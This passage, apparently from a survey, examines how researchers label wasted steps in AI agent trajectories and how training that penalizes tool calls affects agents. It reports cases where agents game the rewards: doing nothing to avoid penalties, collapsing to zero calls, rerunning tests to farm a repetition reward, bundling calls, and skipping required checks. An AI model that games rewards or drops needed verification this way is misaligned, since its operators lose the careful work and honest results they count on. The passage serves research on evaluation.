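0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

or more than twice the true share. An evaluator who knew both error rates could correct the total, though not the individual labels.

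### Why the shares differ so much

A fourth kind of judge gives a much lower figure than *CARE-PO*'s. *MemGUI-Agent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one to clean up training data from 2,956 successful runs on Android phones. It received the task, the action log, step descriptions and screenshots, and judged in a single response whether the run had succeeded and whether each step was reasonable. Steps counted as unreasonable if they were incorrect, redundant or counterproductive. On average, it judged 21.8 of the 28.8 steps in a run reasonable.

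| Source of labels | Runs included | What counts as waste | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE-PO*, first diagnosis | Successful and failed | Could be deleted or merged | 68.0% |
| Iskandar and Gamez, GPT-5.3-Codex | Successful and failed | Did not raise the chance of success | 59.8% |
| Iskandar and Gamez, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Successful and failed | Did not raise the chance of success | 69.2% |
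| Ding and colleagues, PABU on ALFWorld | Successful and failed | Redundant given what the agent knew | 34.1% |
| Ding and colleagues, LAMB on ALFWorld | Successful and failed | Redundant given what the agent knew | 16.4% |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Successful only | Incorrect, redundant or counterproductive | 24.3% |

Differences in definition explain part of the range. In the invoice run, the share of calls counted as waste rose from 11% to 44% with no change in the agent's behaviour. Counting mergeable calls gives a higher share than counting only calls the agent could delete, and the share is higher still when agents can make only one call at a time and often need several related facts.

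Failed runs can also greatly raise the share. In *CARE-PO*'s later test, the untrained 9B model used all 20 of its permitted calls in 15.6% of runs. These runs contained 38% of all its calls, and almost all of the runs ended in a wrong answer. Keeping only successful runs, as Liu, Wu and colleagues did, would exclude nearly all of those calls.

The redundancy rate depends on the tasks and agents chosen, even when the definition stays the same. By Ding and colleagues' labels, LAMB's redundancy rate was 16.40% on ALFWorld, 9.45% on simulated science experiments and 0.94% in a survival game. The science tasks ran in an easy setting that removes walking between rooms and opening doors and containers, which leaves an agent fewer ways to waste steps. PABU had a lower rate on the science tasks, 4.66%, but solved only 61.5% of them, compared with 83.5% for LAMB. Ding and colleagues suggest that PABU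 stopped early on the complicated tasks, where redundant actions usually build up.

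## Experiments that remove or replace a step and run the task again

A judge that calls a step unnecessary is predicting what would have happened without it. An evaluator that can reset the task's environment can test that prediction by removing the step and running the task again. From the point where the step was removed, the evaluator can either replay the remaining actions exactly as recorded or let the agent choose new ones, and the two methods can give different results.

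### Replaying the recorded actions

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to label steps for training small agents. Its algorithm makes almost the same cuts as Action Elimination, but it replays the remaining actions in the real environment. The environment shows which actions fail, so nobody has to write down each action's preconditions and effects. The algorithm removes a step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it. If the task still succeeds, it labels all the removed steps redundant. If the task fails, it restores them and labels the first one necessary.

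A run can fail after a step is deleted even if that step was unnecessary, because the step may only have made up for another useless one. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The trip to the bathroom achieves nothing, so both the trip and the return are redundant. But if an evaluator removes only the return, the agent is still in the bathroom when it tries to take the clothes, and the run fails. The algorithm handles this case correctly because it tests the trip to the bathroom first, and once that is removed, the return can be removed too.

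The algorithm can still make the same mistake elsewhere. Suppose the agent has to lock a window and flips the lock three times when one flip would do. Removing any one flip leaves the window unlocked, and no flip makes another impossible. The algorithm therefore labels all three necessary, although any two of them could be removed together.

Success after a deletion is much stronger evidence, provided that the success check is complete.

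Wen and colleagues show the labels for a run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. The agent went to a drawer, opened it and found nothing, then went to a second drawer, opened it and found a spoon. It then went to a countertop, took a knife, went to the sink, washed the knife, went to the side table and put the knife down. The algorithm labels the first four of these ten steps redundant and the other six necessary. The replay has to check that the goal is met as well as that the actions work, because if the washing step is removed, every later action still works but the knife on the table is dirty.

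These labels depend on hindsight. When the agent opened the first drawer, it did not know where the knife was, and a kitchen drawer is a sensible place to look. Under Ding and colleagues' rule for LAMB, which is based only on what the agent knew beforehand, neither search would be redundant. Replay cannot distinguish a first look in a drawer from a second look after the agent has already found it empty, because the task succeeds without either.

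### Steps that only gather information

Fixed replay has a more basic problem when a step gave the agent information. The agent used that information to choose its later actions, and those actions stay in the recording after the evaluator deletes the step.

Suppose an evaluator applies the algorithm to the nine-step invoice run with a checker that looks only at the ledger. The algorithm removes the three visits to folders A and B. It also removes the visit to C and the step of reading the invoice, which depends on that visit. The replay still succeeds because the recorded "write" action already contains the amount. The algorithm then removes the final check, leaving only three steps: open the ledger, write the amount and submit. Someone who already knew the amount could take this route, but it breaks the rule that the amount must come from the invoice, and the checker cannot detect that.

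Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling all information-gathering steps, such as examining an object, necessary by default, because replay cannot show whether the agent needed them. This also makes the edited runs safer to train on, since an agent trained on the three-step invoice run might learn to write amounts it had never read. But the rule did not protect the search for the knife, because opening a drawer changes the drawer's state and so does not count as information gathering.

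In ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, most steps change something, so the exemption covers few of them. It covers more in ScienceWorld, a simulation of scientific experiments, where agents often look at objects, read instructions and take temperatures. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues sort ScienceWorld's actions by verb, keep every information-gathering step and test only the rest. They acknowledge that this may keep some useless steps. For example, a second reading of the same thermometer would count as necessary even if the temperature could not have changed.

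For the invoice run, the verdict depends almost entirely on what the evaluator exempts:

| Exempt from deletion | Steps left | Steps called redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 6 |
| Reading a document | 5 | 4 |
| Reading a document or opening anything | 9 | 0 |

If the evaluator exempts only the reading step and keeps whatever that step depends on, here opening folder C, the result is the hindsight minimum of five steps. None of the three rules gives the seven steps of the foresight standard.

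### Training on the labels

In Wen and colleagues' training method, a successful run earns 10 points minus the fraction of its steps that are redundant (0.4 for the knife run). Each necessary step also earns a small bonus. Every five rounds, the agent trains on some of its old runs with the redundant steps removed. Wen and colleagues argue that an agent would rarely produce runs without redundant steps by itself. If each step independently has a 20% chance of being redundant, about 11% of ten-step runs have no redundant steps, compared with about 0.1% of thirty-step runs.

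With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, the method succeeded on 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 71.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.7% and 67.2% for GiGPO, the best competing training method. Successful runs averaged 7.91 steps on ALFWorld and 5.15 on WebShop, compared with 8.76 and 5.33 for GiGPO. With the 7B version, success rates rose to 95.3% and 82.0%, compared with 88.3% and 76.0% for the best competing methods. On ScienceWorld, where the exemption covers many more steps, the gain over GiGPO was only about two percentage points.

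The deletion labels may not account for all of the gains, because the method also corrects badly formatted actions and lets the agent try again from just before a mistake. The gains also don't show that searching the drawers was wrong. Knives may be on countertops more often than in any particular drawer, in which case the agent learns where to look first when those searches are penalized. In a home where objects lay in random places, the agent could learn only to search less from the same labels.

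Replay is fairly fast because it doesn't involve the model. On ALFWorld, it added 61 seconds to each round of training, compared with 117 seconds to generate the runs. But replay cannot label the steps of failed runs, so Wen and colleagues trained a second small model to predict which of those steps were redundant.

### Letting the agent continue

An evaluator can instead restore the run to a chosen point, remove or change a step, and let the agent choose every later step. An agent that has not read the invoice then has no amount to write, so the test accounts for the information a step provides.

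Success alone doesn't show that a deleted step was unnecessary, because the agent can take it later, so the evaluator also has to compare the lengths of the runs. If the evaluator deletes the second visit to folder A, the agent will probably go straight on to C and finish one step sooner. If the evaluator deletes the first visit to B, the agent still doesn't know what B contains and will probably open it next, so the run will be as long as before. In this example, a free continuation gives the same verdicts as the foresight standard.

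In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one document at a time from the search results an agent had read, then let it continue from there. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with at most four searches per question. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. An early result doesn't mention a party, but it names the governor, Linda Lingle, and the agent needs that name for its next search.

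They scored each deletion by its effect on the answer, on the quality of the next search and on the number of turns. Across 23,322 deletions, 35.7% of the documents were what they call *bridge evidence*. Removing such a document made the run worse on balance, although the document did not help a model that had to answer from it alone. A document's usefulness to the run was almost uncorrelated with its usefulness as the only source for an answer (−0.026). A judge that checked only whether a search had returned part of the answer would therefore mark many useful searches as redundant.

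I would not read the 35.7% as the share of documents that the agent needed.

The median deletion changed nothing, and the average combined score was 1.391, just below the no-effect score of 1.4. Deletions therefore seem to have helped about as much as they hurt, as one would expect if many of the changes were random. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues turned off random sampling but acknowledge that this does not make a language model's output exactly reproducible. They report no control in which the agent continued from the same point with nothing deleted, so it is unclear how many runs would have got worse without a deletion.

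The agent's queries are better evidence that documents influence the search. Names and other entities concentrated in relevant documents appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. Even so, deleting a document is different from deleting a step, because a search can be necessary even if the agent needs only one of the ten documents it returns.

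### Looking for the effect of a single step

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tried to measure how much individual steps affect the result. They recorded 499 episodes in which an agent running GPT-5.5 had to find the files that a programmer would need to change to fix a bug. They define the effect of replacing action *a* with action *a′* at step *t* as

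θ = E[Y with a′ − Y with a | the run before step t]

*Y* is the result, here the share of the right files that the agent found. The run before step *t* stays fixed, and everything after *t* may change. The effect of a step depends on what replaces it, so opening a particular file may look valuable compared with opening an irrelevant one but useless compared with opening a better one.

To estimate such effects, they restored 38 of the episodes at five points each and let the agent finish the task several times from each point. Where the agent's next action varied between runs, they compared the average results from successive points. Where it always took the same action, they substituted a different one, executed it and let the agent continue from the actual output. They ran 1,901 continuations from the 190 points, which took 12.7 hours.

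About 5% of the 190 estimated effects passed the usual test of statistical significance, the share expected by chance if no step mattered. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. At half of the points, every continuation gave the same result. The agent found every right file in 94% of the 499 episodes, so it could probably recover from most single changes.

The experiment could have detected only large effects, so these results do not show that the steps had no effect. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 90% and 80%, an evaluator needs about 200 runs of each version. Testing every step of a 20-step run would take 4,200 runs, including those of the unchanged version. At the speed of He and colleagues' replays, that is about 28 hours for a single trajectory. Even then, a step that makes the run longer without affecting the result would show no effect.

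He and colleagues also warn against judging a step by whether later steps use its output. A search that returns nothing may lead the agent to leave the wrong directory, even though it adds almost no text to the record. The agent may also read a long file that adds thousands of words, then act just as it would have without reading it.

### How seeing the end changes the verdict

Replay could not identify the steps that mattered, so He and colleagues had no correct answers to grade a judge model against. Instead, they tested whether the step it blamed changed with how much of the run it was given. The same model judged each of 70 episodes twice, once given the whole run and its outcome, and once given only the first 60% of the run without the outcome. With the whole run, it blamed a later step in 59 episodes and the same step in 10. On average, its choice moved later by 54% of the run's length.

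Part of this shift is built into the test, because a judge that sees only the first 60% cannot blame a later step. A judge that always blamed the last step it could see would shift by about 0.4. The measured shift is larger, so the extra information probably also changed how the judge chose. Two other judge models, tested on 23 of the episodes, shifted by 0.43 and 0.39, which is weaker evidence. The test hid the outcome and the later steps together, so it cannot separate their effects.

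Some bias is likely because later steps are partly consequences of the step being judged. For example, a long detour could result from a bad early step or from a confusingly organized repository. A judge that sees the detour and notices the confusing repository has less reason to suspect the early step, even if the two causes are unrelated. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. A judge that treats the later steps as given can also credit them with results that the early step made possible.

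When the judge saw the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose had opened or revealed one of the right files, compared with 41% of all steps. He and colleagues conclude that the judge was identifying relevant steps rather than steps that had changed the result. They tested blame, not redundancy, but a judge that sees the whole run when labeling redundant calls could make a similar mistake.

### Steps that back each other up

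Testing steps one at a time can make almost all of them look unnecessary. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that, across four models, deleting a single step of written reasoning changed the answer for only 0.9% of steps on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 4.1% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The models could not necessarily have skipped the other 99% or 96% of their steps all at once. If a model does a calculation twice, either copy can be deleted as long as the other remains.

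The remaining text may also contain the answer. For one model, QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the reasoning was enough to recover the right answer in every trace tested. Deleting an early step from such a trace leaves the answer in the text, just as deleting the step that reads the invoice leaves the recorded amount.

The paper's main test, which cuts the reasoning short, avoids this problem. In 1,880 correct traces, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps could be cut from the end, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. When GPT-4o mini answered from the same opening steps, the range fell to between 31% and 60%, so the amount of redundancy depends partly on which model uses the text.

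These figures use the hindsight standard, because the researchers found each cutoff by checking the model's answers against the correct one. A lucky guess would therefore count as the end of the necessary reasoning. The researchers also never tested the models with zero steps, so some models may not have needed even the first one. Deciding when to stop is much harder without the correct answer. A simple rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps mentioned the same number cut its output by 68%, but its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

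Each of two actions can also serve as a backup for the other. Suppose an agent saves a file twice with no changes in between. The run still succeeds if either save is removed, but fails if both are. Wen and colleagues' algorithm would correctly remove only one, but because it works from front to back, it would label the first save redundant and the second necessary. By the foresight standard, the second save is the redundant one, because the file was already saved.

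### When replay is not possible

All these experiments require an environment the evaluator can restore. When He and colleagues repeated 100 actions three times each, they got identical output every time, but their agent could only read files. An evaluator cannot unsend an email or expect a live website to stay the same between runs.

*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) points out that recorded clicks in graphical programs fail when a window moves, the screen resolution changes or an update alters the layout. Deleting a step can also make later clicks fail. If the agent closed a sidebar and the evaluator deletes that step, every later click may land in the wrong place. The replay then fails, and the step looks necessary even if the sidebar had nothing to do with the task.

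EchoPath, which reuses recorded actions to save time on repeated tasks, stores a picture of each button and looks for it on the current screen before clicking. It stops the replay if the program is not in the expected state. An evaluator could use the same picture matching to prevent failures caused only by a changed layout, but this would not restore data that had changed since the original run.

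Even perfect replay would not reveal the shortest route, because an irreducible run can still be longer than necessary, like the four-move route in the rooms example. An evaluator could block the move to room 2 and let the agent continue, but an agent, unlike an optimal planner, may miss the shorter route. If it fails or takes longer, the original route may still not be the shortest.

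## Training experiments that reward agents for taking fewer steps

A bad reference length in a benchmark makes agents' scores wrong but doesn't change how the agents act. When researchers train an agent on such a score, the agent learns whatever raises it, so the error can teach the agent bad behavior.

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*. The agent attempts each task several times, a program gives each run a reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in runs with above-average rewards. A step here is a tool call, usually a web search or a short program.

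### A fixed price per call

The simplest scheme gives one point for success and subtracts a fixed penalty for each call. With a penalty of 0.1, a successful run with 12 calls earns −0.2, while an agent that gives up immediately earns 0. A smaller penalty avoids this, but Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act Wisely* that it then has little effect on training, because the difference in reward between success and failure is much larger.

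That holds only while some runs fail. Training usually divides differences in reward by their spread within the group of runs. If every run succeeds, the rewards differ only because of the number of calls, and even a tiny penalty per call has its full effect. The pressure to cut calls is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent always solves, where a check is most likely to look useless.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalized bad actions without rewarding success. The success rate fell to zero every time, because an agent that does nothing avoids every penalty. For the same reason, they advise against penalizing unproductive steps.

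### The shortest correct run as the reference

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, replace the fixed price with a comparison. Their method, OTC-PO, uses the fewest calls in any correct run on the same question as the reference, *n*. In the version that compares several runs, a correct run with *m* calls earns

sin(πm / (m + n)) if n is above 0

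cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n is 0

Here *c* is a constant set to the maximum number of calls or turns. A run that matches the reference earns 1, and one with twice as many calls earns 0.87. The formula multiplies the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer earns nothing. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead, the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

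This reference needs no human solution and adapts to each model's existing knowledge, but it depends partly on luck. In the invoice task, an agent that picks folders at random opens C first a quarter of the time. In a group of eight runs, there is a 90% chance that at least one does so, which would set the reference at the hindsight minimum of five steps. A faultless search that found the invoice in the third folder would then earn less than the lucky run.

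The reference also changes as the agent trains, because Wang and colleagues use the lowest count found so far, which can fall but never rise. Suppose an agent normally needs two searches to answer a question, and a correct run with two searches earns 1. Then it guesses correctly once without searching, and *n* becomes 0. With *c* = 4, a correct run with two searches now earns only 0.71, although the question is no easier.

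An agent rewarded for making fewer tool calls can eventually stop making them. Once every run in a group makes zero calls, training can't compare runs that searched with runs that didn't, so it can't learn that a search would have helped. *CARE-PO* reports this collapse in its own test of OTC-PO with Qwen3.5-27B. After 300 rounds of training, the agent made 0.01 calls per run. In a longer experiment, its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse, but the 27B model also trained at a higher learning rate, so size may not be the reason.

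Even without a collapse, rewarding fewer steps can lower accuracy on questions that need more searching. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compared OTC-PO with training for correct answers alone, using Qwen3-4B. On questions that usually need one search, search calls fell from 1.41 to 1.02 and accuracy stayed at 55%. On questions that combine several facts, calls fell from 3.16 to 2.06 and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%.

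Some reported losses are less serious than they sound. *AdaTIR* (2026) cites a 14.2% drop in OTC-PO's accuracy on mathematics. That matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' results, a difference of one question on a 30-question exam.

### A budget fixed before training

*CARE-PO* avoids the moving reference by setting a *reference budget* for each task before training:

1. A judge model reads a successful run and reduces it to a chain of essential steps. It also lists the evidence that those steps found.
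2. The length of the chain becomes the proposed budget.
3. A second prompt assumes that the budget is too low. It checks that every step relies only on the question or earlier results, that the chain is coherent, and that an agent could really finish in that many calls.
4. If the check fails, the judge tries again with a larger budget. If the budget reaches the length of the original run, the researchers drop the task.

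The original runs for the 300 training tasks had 7 to 12 calls, and the budgets are 3 to 5. The budgets follow the hindsight standard, because the judge has already seen which searches led to the answer. They are not necessarily minimums, since late in training the 9B model's successful runs on tasks with a budget of 5 averaged 2.9 calls.

The reward for a run is

R = [c + (1 − c) × b × Cov] × [1 + λ tanh(γ(1 − u))]

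u = S/B + (1 − Cov)

The symbols mean the following:

- *c* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.
- *Cov* is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the results of the agent's calls.
- *b* sets the partial credit for evidence found in a failed run, and is at most 0.30.
- *S* is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice, and *B* is the reference budget.
- *u* is the run's cost, measured in budgets.
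- *λ* is 0.5. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the second bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5.
- *γ* sets the price of a call. It is 1.5 when the prompt asks for low effort, 0.67 when it asks for high effort, and 1 when it mentions neither. One trained model can therefore work in either way.

With these values, a failed run gets a reward of at most 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, and a successful run always gets more than 0.5, so a failed run cannot score higher than a successful one by making fewer calls.

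Suppose a run succeeds, finds all the evidence and repeats nothing, and the prompt does not mention effort. Its reward depends on the budget as follows:

| Calls | Reward with a budget of 3 | Reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Going one call over the budget lowers the reward by 0.16 when the budget is 3 and by 0.05 when it is 10, so the agent has more freedom to explore on longer tasks.

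The term 1 − *Cov* penalizes the agent for evidence it didn't gather. If the agent guesses correctly without any calls, *S* and *Cov* are both 0, so *u* is 1 and the reward is 1.00. Without the penalty, *u* would be 0 and the reward would be 1.38, more than any run with a search would receive. With the penalty, an agent that finds all the evidence in two calls on a budget of three receives 1.16, more than it would for guessing correctly.

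But the penalty also applies to an agent that reaches the right answer from other evidence. If it makes three calls on a budget of three and finds none of the listed evidence, *u* is 2 and the reward is 0.62. An evidence list taken from one run has the same weakness as a single reference solution.

To further protect against collapse, *CARE-PO* adds the original successful run to each group of eight new ones, so at least one run in every group makes calls.

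### Results at three model sizes

Each entry below gives the success rate on 165 GAIA questions, followed by the average number of calls. The last two columns are the two effort settings of *CARE-PO*:

| Qwen3.5 model | Untrained | OTC-PO | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
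| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

The 27B result for OTC-PO comes from a version saved before the collapse.

On this benchmark, the trained models made fewer calls than the untrained ones without losing accuracy. But a model trained on the same tasks for success alone might have improved more, so these results do not show that the penalty on calls was harmless. Much of the reduction in calls also came from hopeless runs. At 9B with low effort, runs that used all 20 permitted calls accounted for 58.5% of the reduction.

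Four other benchmarks, mostly with questions that combine two facts, leave fewer calls to cut. The 9B model at low effort made 23% as many calls as before, and its success rate on 2Wiki, one of the four, fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. It lost accuracy on all four benchmarks at both effort settings. The 4B and 27B models cut their calls less and had no significant losses in accuracy.

A small difference in the number of calls can come with a large difference in accuracy. On HotpotQA, the untrained 4B model answered 45.2% of questions correctly, averaging 2.89 calls per question. *CARE-PO* at low effort scored 44.8% with 1.25 calls, while OTC-PO scored 30.6% with 0.77.

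It is unclear how much the evidence charge contributes. Removing it from the 9B model's training raised the average number of calls from 3.42 to 4.00 and left the success rate almost unchanged. But OTC-PO did not collapse at that size either, so this test cannot show whether the charge prevents collapse.

### What happens without examples of needed calls

AKBE, a method from Chen, Zong and colleagues, selects runs for extra training instead of penalizing tool calls. The agent attempts each question both with and without tools. If only runs with tools succeed, the agent gets extra training on the correct run with the fewest calls. If a run without tools succeeds, the agent gets extra training on that run instead.

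They then left out parts of this extra training. The results for Qwen3-4B on questions that combine several facts were:

| Training | Accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 45.4% | 3.16 |
| Full AKBE | 46.9% | 2.60 |
| AKBE without examples of needed tool use | 43.6% | 2.15 |
| AKBE with only those examples | 46.0% | 2.85 |

Without examples of needed tool use, the extra training data only shows the agent answering questions without tools. Each example correctly treats tools as unnecessary for its question, since the agent did answer it without them. But the agent also stopped making calls on questions where it needed them, so correct labels for unnecessary steps can still teach an agent to skip necessary ones.

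Some of the labels may also be wrong, because AKBE makes eight attempts without tools and needs only one to succeed. An agent that guesses the answer one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one correct guess in eight attempts. AKBE would then usually train the agent to answer that question without searching.

### Fewer steps without less work

An agent can also lower its step count by doing more in each step. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which used no step penalty, a programming agent proposed five possible actions at each step and a second model chose one. The average run fell from 46.4 steps to 35.9, but the total cost rose to 2.32 times the original. A reward based on steps alone would favour this arrangement.

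An agent can also replace calls with reasoning, which a step count leaves out. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reason longer between calls make fewer calls, and more of those calls succeed. In *CARE-PO*, however, the 9B model at low effort generated 45% fewer tokens, so extra reasoning did not replace the missing calls.

An agent can game a count of steps most easily by bundling several calls into one step. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) counts individual calls instead, and on a four-call task it penalizes only calls beyond the sixth. But counting calls can encourage an agent to combine several actions in one script. None of these training experiments measures how much a step penalty increases bundling.

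Some developers instead encourage agents to take more steps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty for agents that stop before making a minimum number of calls. An agent can avoid this penalty by making useless calls. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that when a judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and test a program, an agent can rerun the same test. The paper therefore adds penalties for repetition.

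### Waste or caution?

These experiments can be read as evidence that step penalties remove waste without reducing accuracy. Yan and colleagues compared call counts only among correct runs and cut tool use on visual questions from 98% to 2%, while accuracy rose. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC-PO's efficiency reward to a system that checks scientific claims. Calls per claim fell from 1.05 to 0.74, and accuracy rose by four to five percentage points.

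*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also compares each run with the correct run that made the fewest calls, but reduces the penalty for extra calls on questions that the agent often fails. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way made 18% fewer calls and scored about 7% higher than with ordinary training. Fewer calls can plausibly improve accuracy, since irrelevant search results can lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have been right without them.

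The other reading is that step penalties also remove caution, which pass/fail tests do not detect. Li and Shi trained agents on simulated administration and customer service tasks, rewarding only success. The agents solved the tasks, but in nearly every run they broke rules such as the requirement to check a precondition before acting. Adding penalties for breaking the rules brought violations close to zero while success stayed high, so the success rate could not be used to tell careful agents from careless ones. These agents had no step penalty, which would have given them another reason to skip the checks.

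*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. At the end of training, success on unfamiliar tasks was 75% with the bonus and 83% without it. With a different basic reward, success was 79% with the bonus and 87% without it. Success on the training tasks stayed high throughout, so a test on familiar tasks would have missed this gap. But each figure comes from only 100 runs, and the best versions saved during training differed little with or without the bonus.

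Penalizing extra calls can also discourage checking. With a budget of 3 in *CARE-PO*, a fourth call to confirm the answer lowers the reward for success from 1.00 to 0.84. Ignoring partial credit, the check raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by about a fifth, for example from 70% to 84%. If the agent is already right more than 84% of the time, no check can raise the expected reward. Yet in the earlier example, where an unnoticed mistake was 100 times as bad as an extra check, checking was worthwhile even at a 2% mistake rate.

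A benchmark of ordinary size could easily miss this loss. A check that prevents a mistake in 2% of runs adds about three correct answers on GAIA's 165 questions. The 9B model's success rate at low effort had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across three repetitions, or nearly four questions.

To tell the two readings apart, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalizing only one of them for each step, and then test both on paired tasks like those in *ParanoiaEval*, where a single fact determines whether a precaution is needed. If the penalty removes only waste, the agent will drop the precaution only where it is unnecessary, but if the penalty removes caution, the agent will drop it in both versions. The researchers would have to examine the runs as well as the results because, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out, passing an external check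 cannot establish what the agent itself verified.

For searches and other tool calls, these experiments could compare questions the model can answer unaided with those it cannot. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) makes this comparison for models that can zoom in on images. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL made far fewer calls on both kinds of question. The tool did less harm mainly because the model called it less often, not because the model had learned when to use it.
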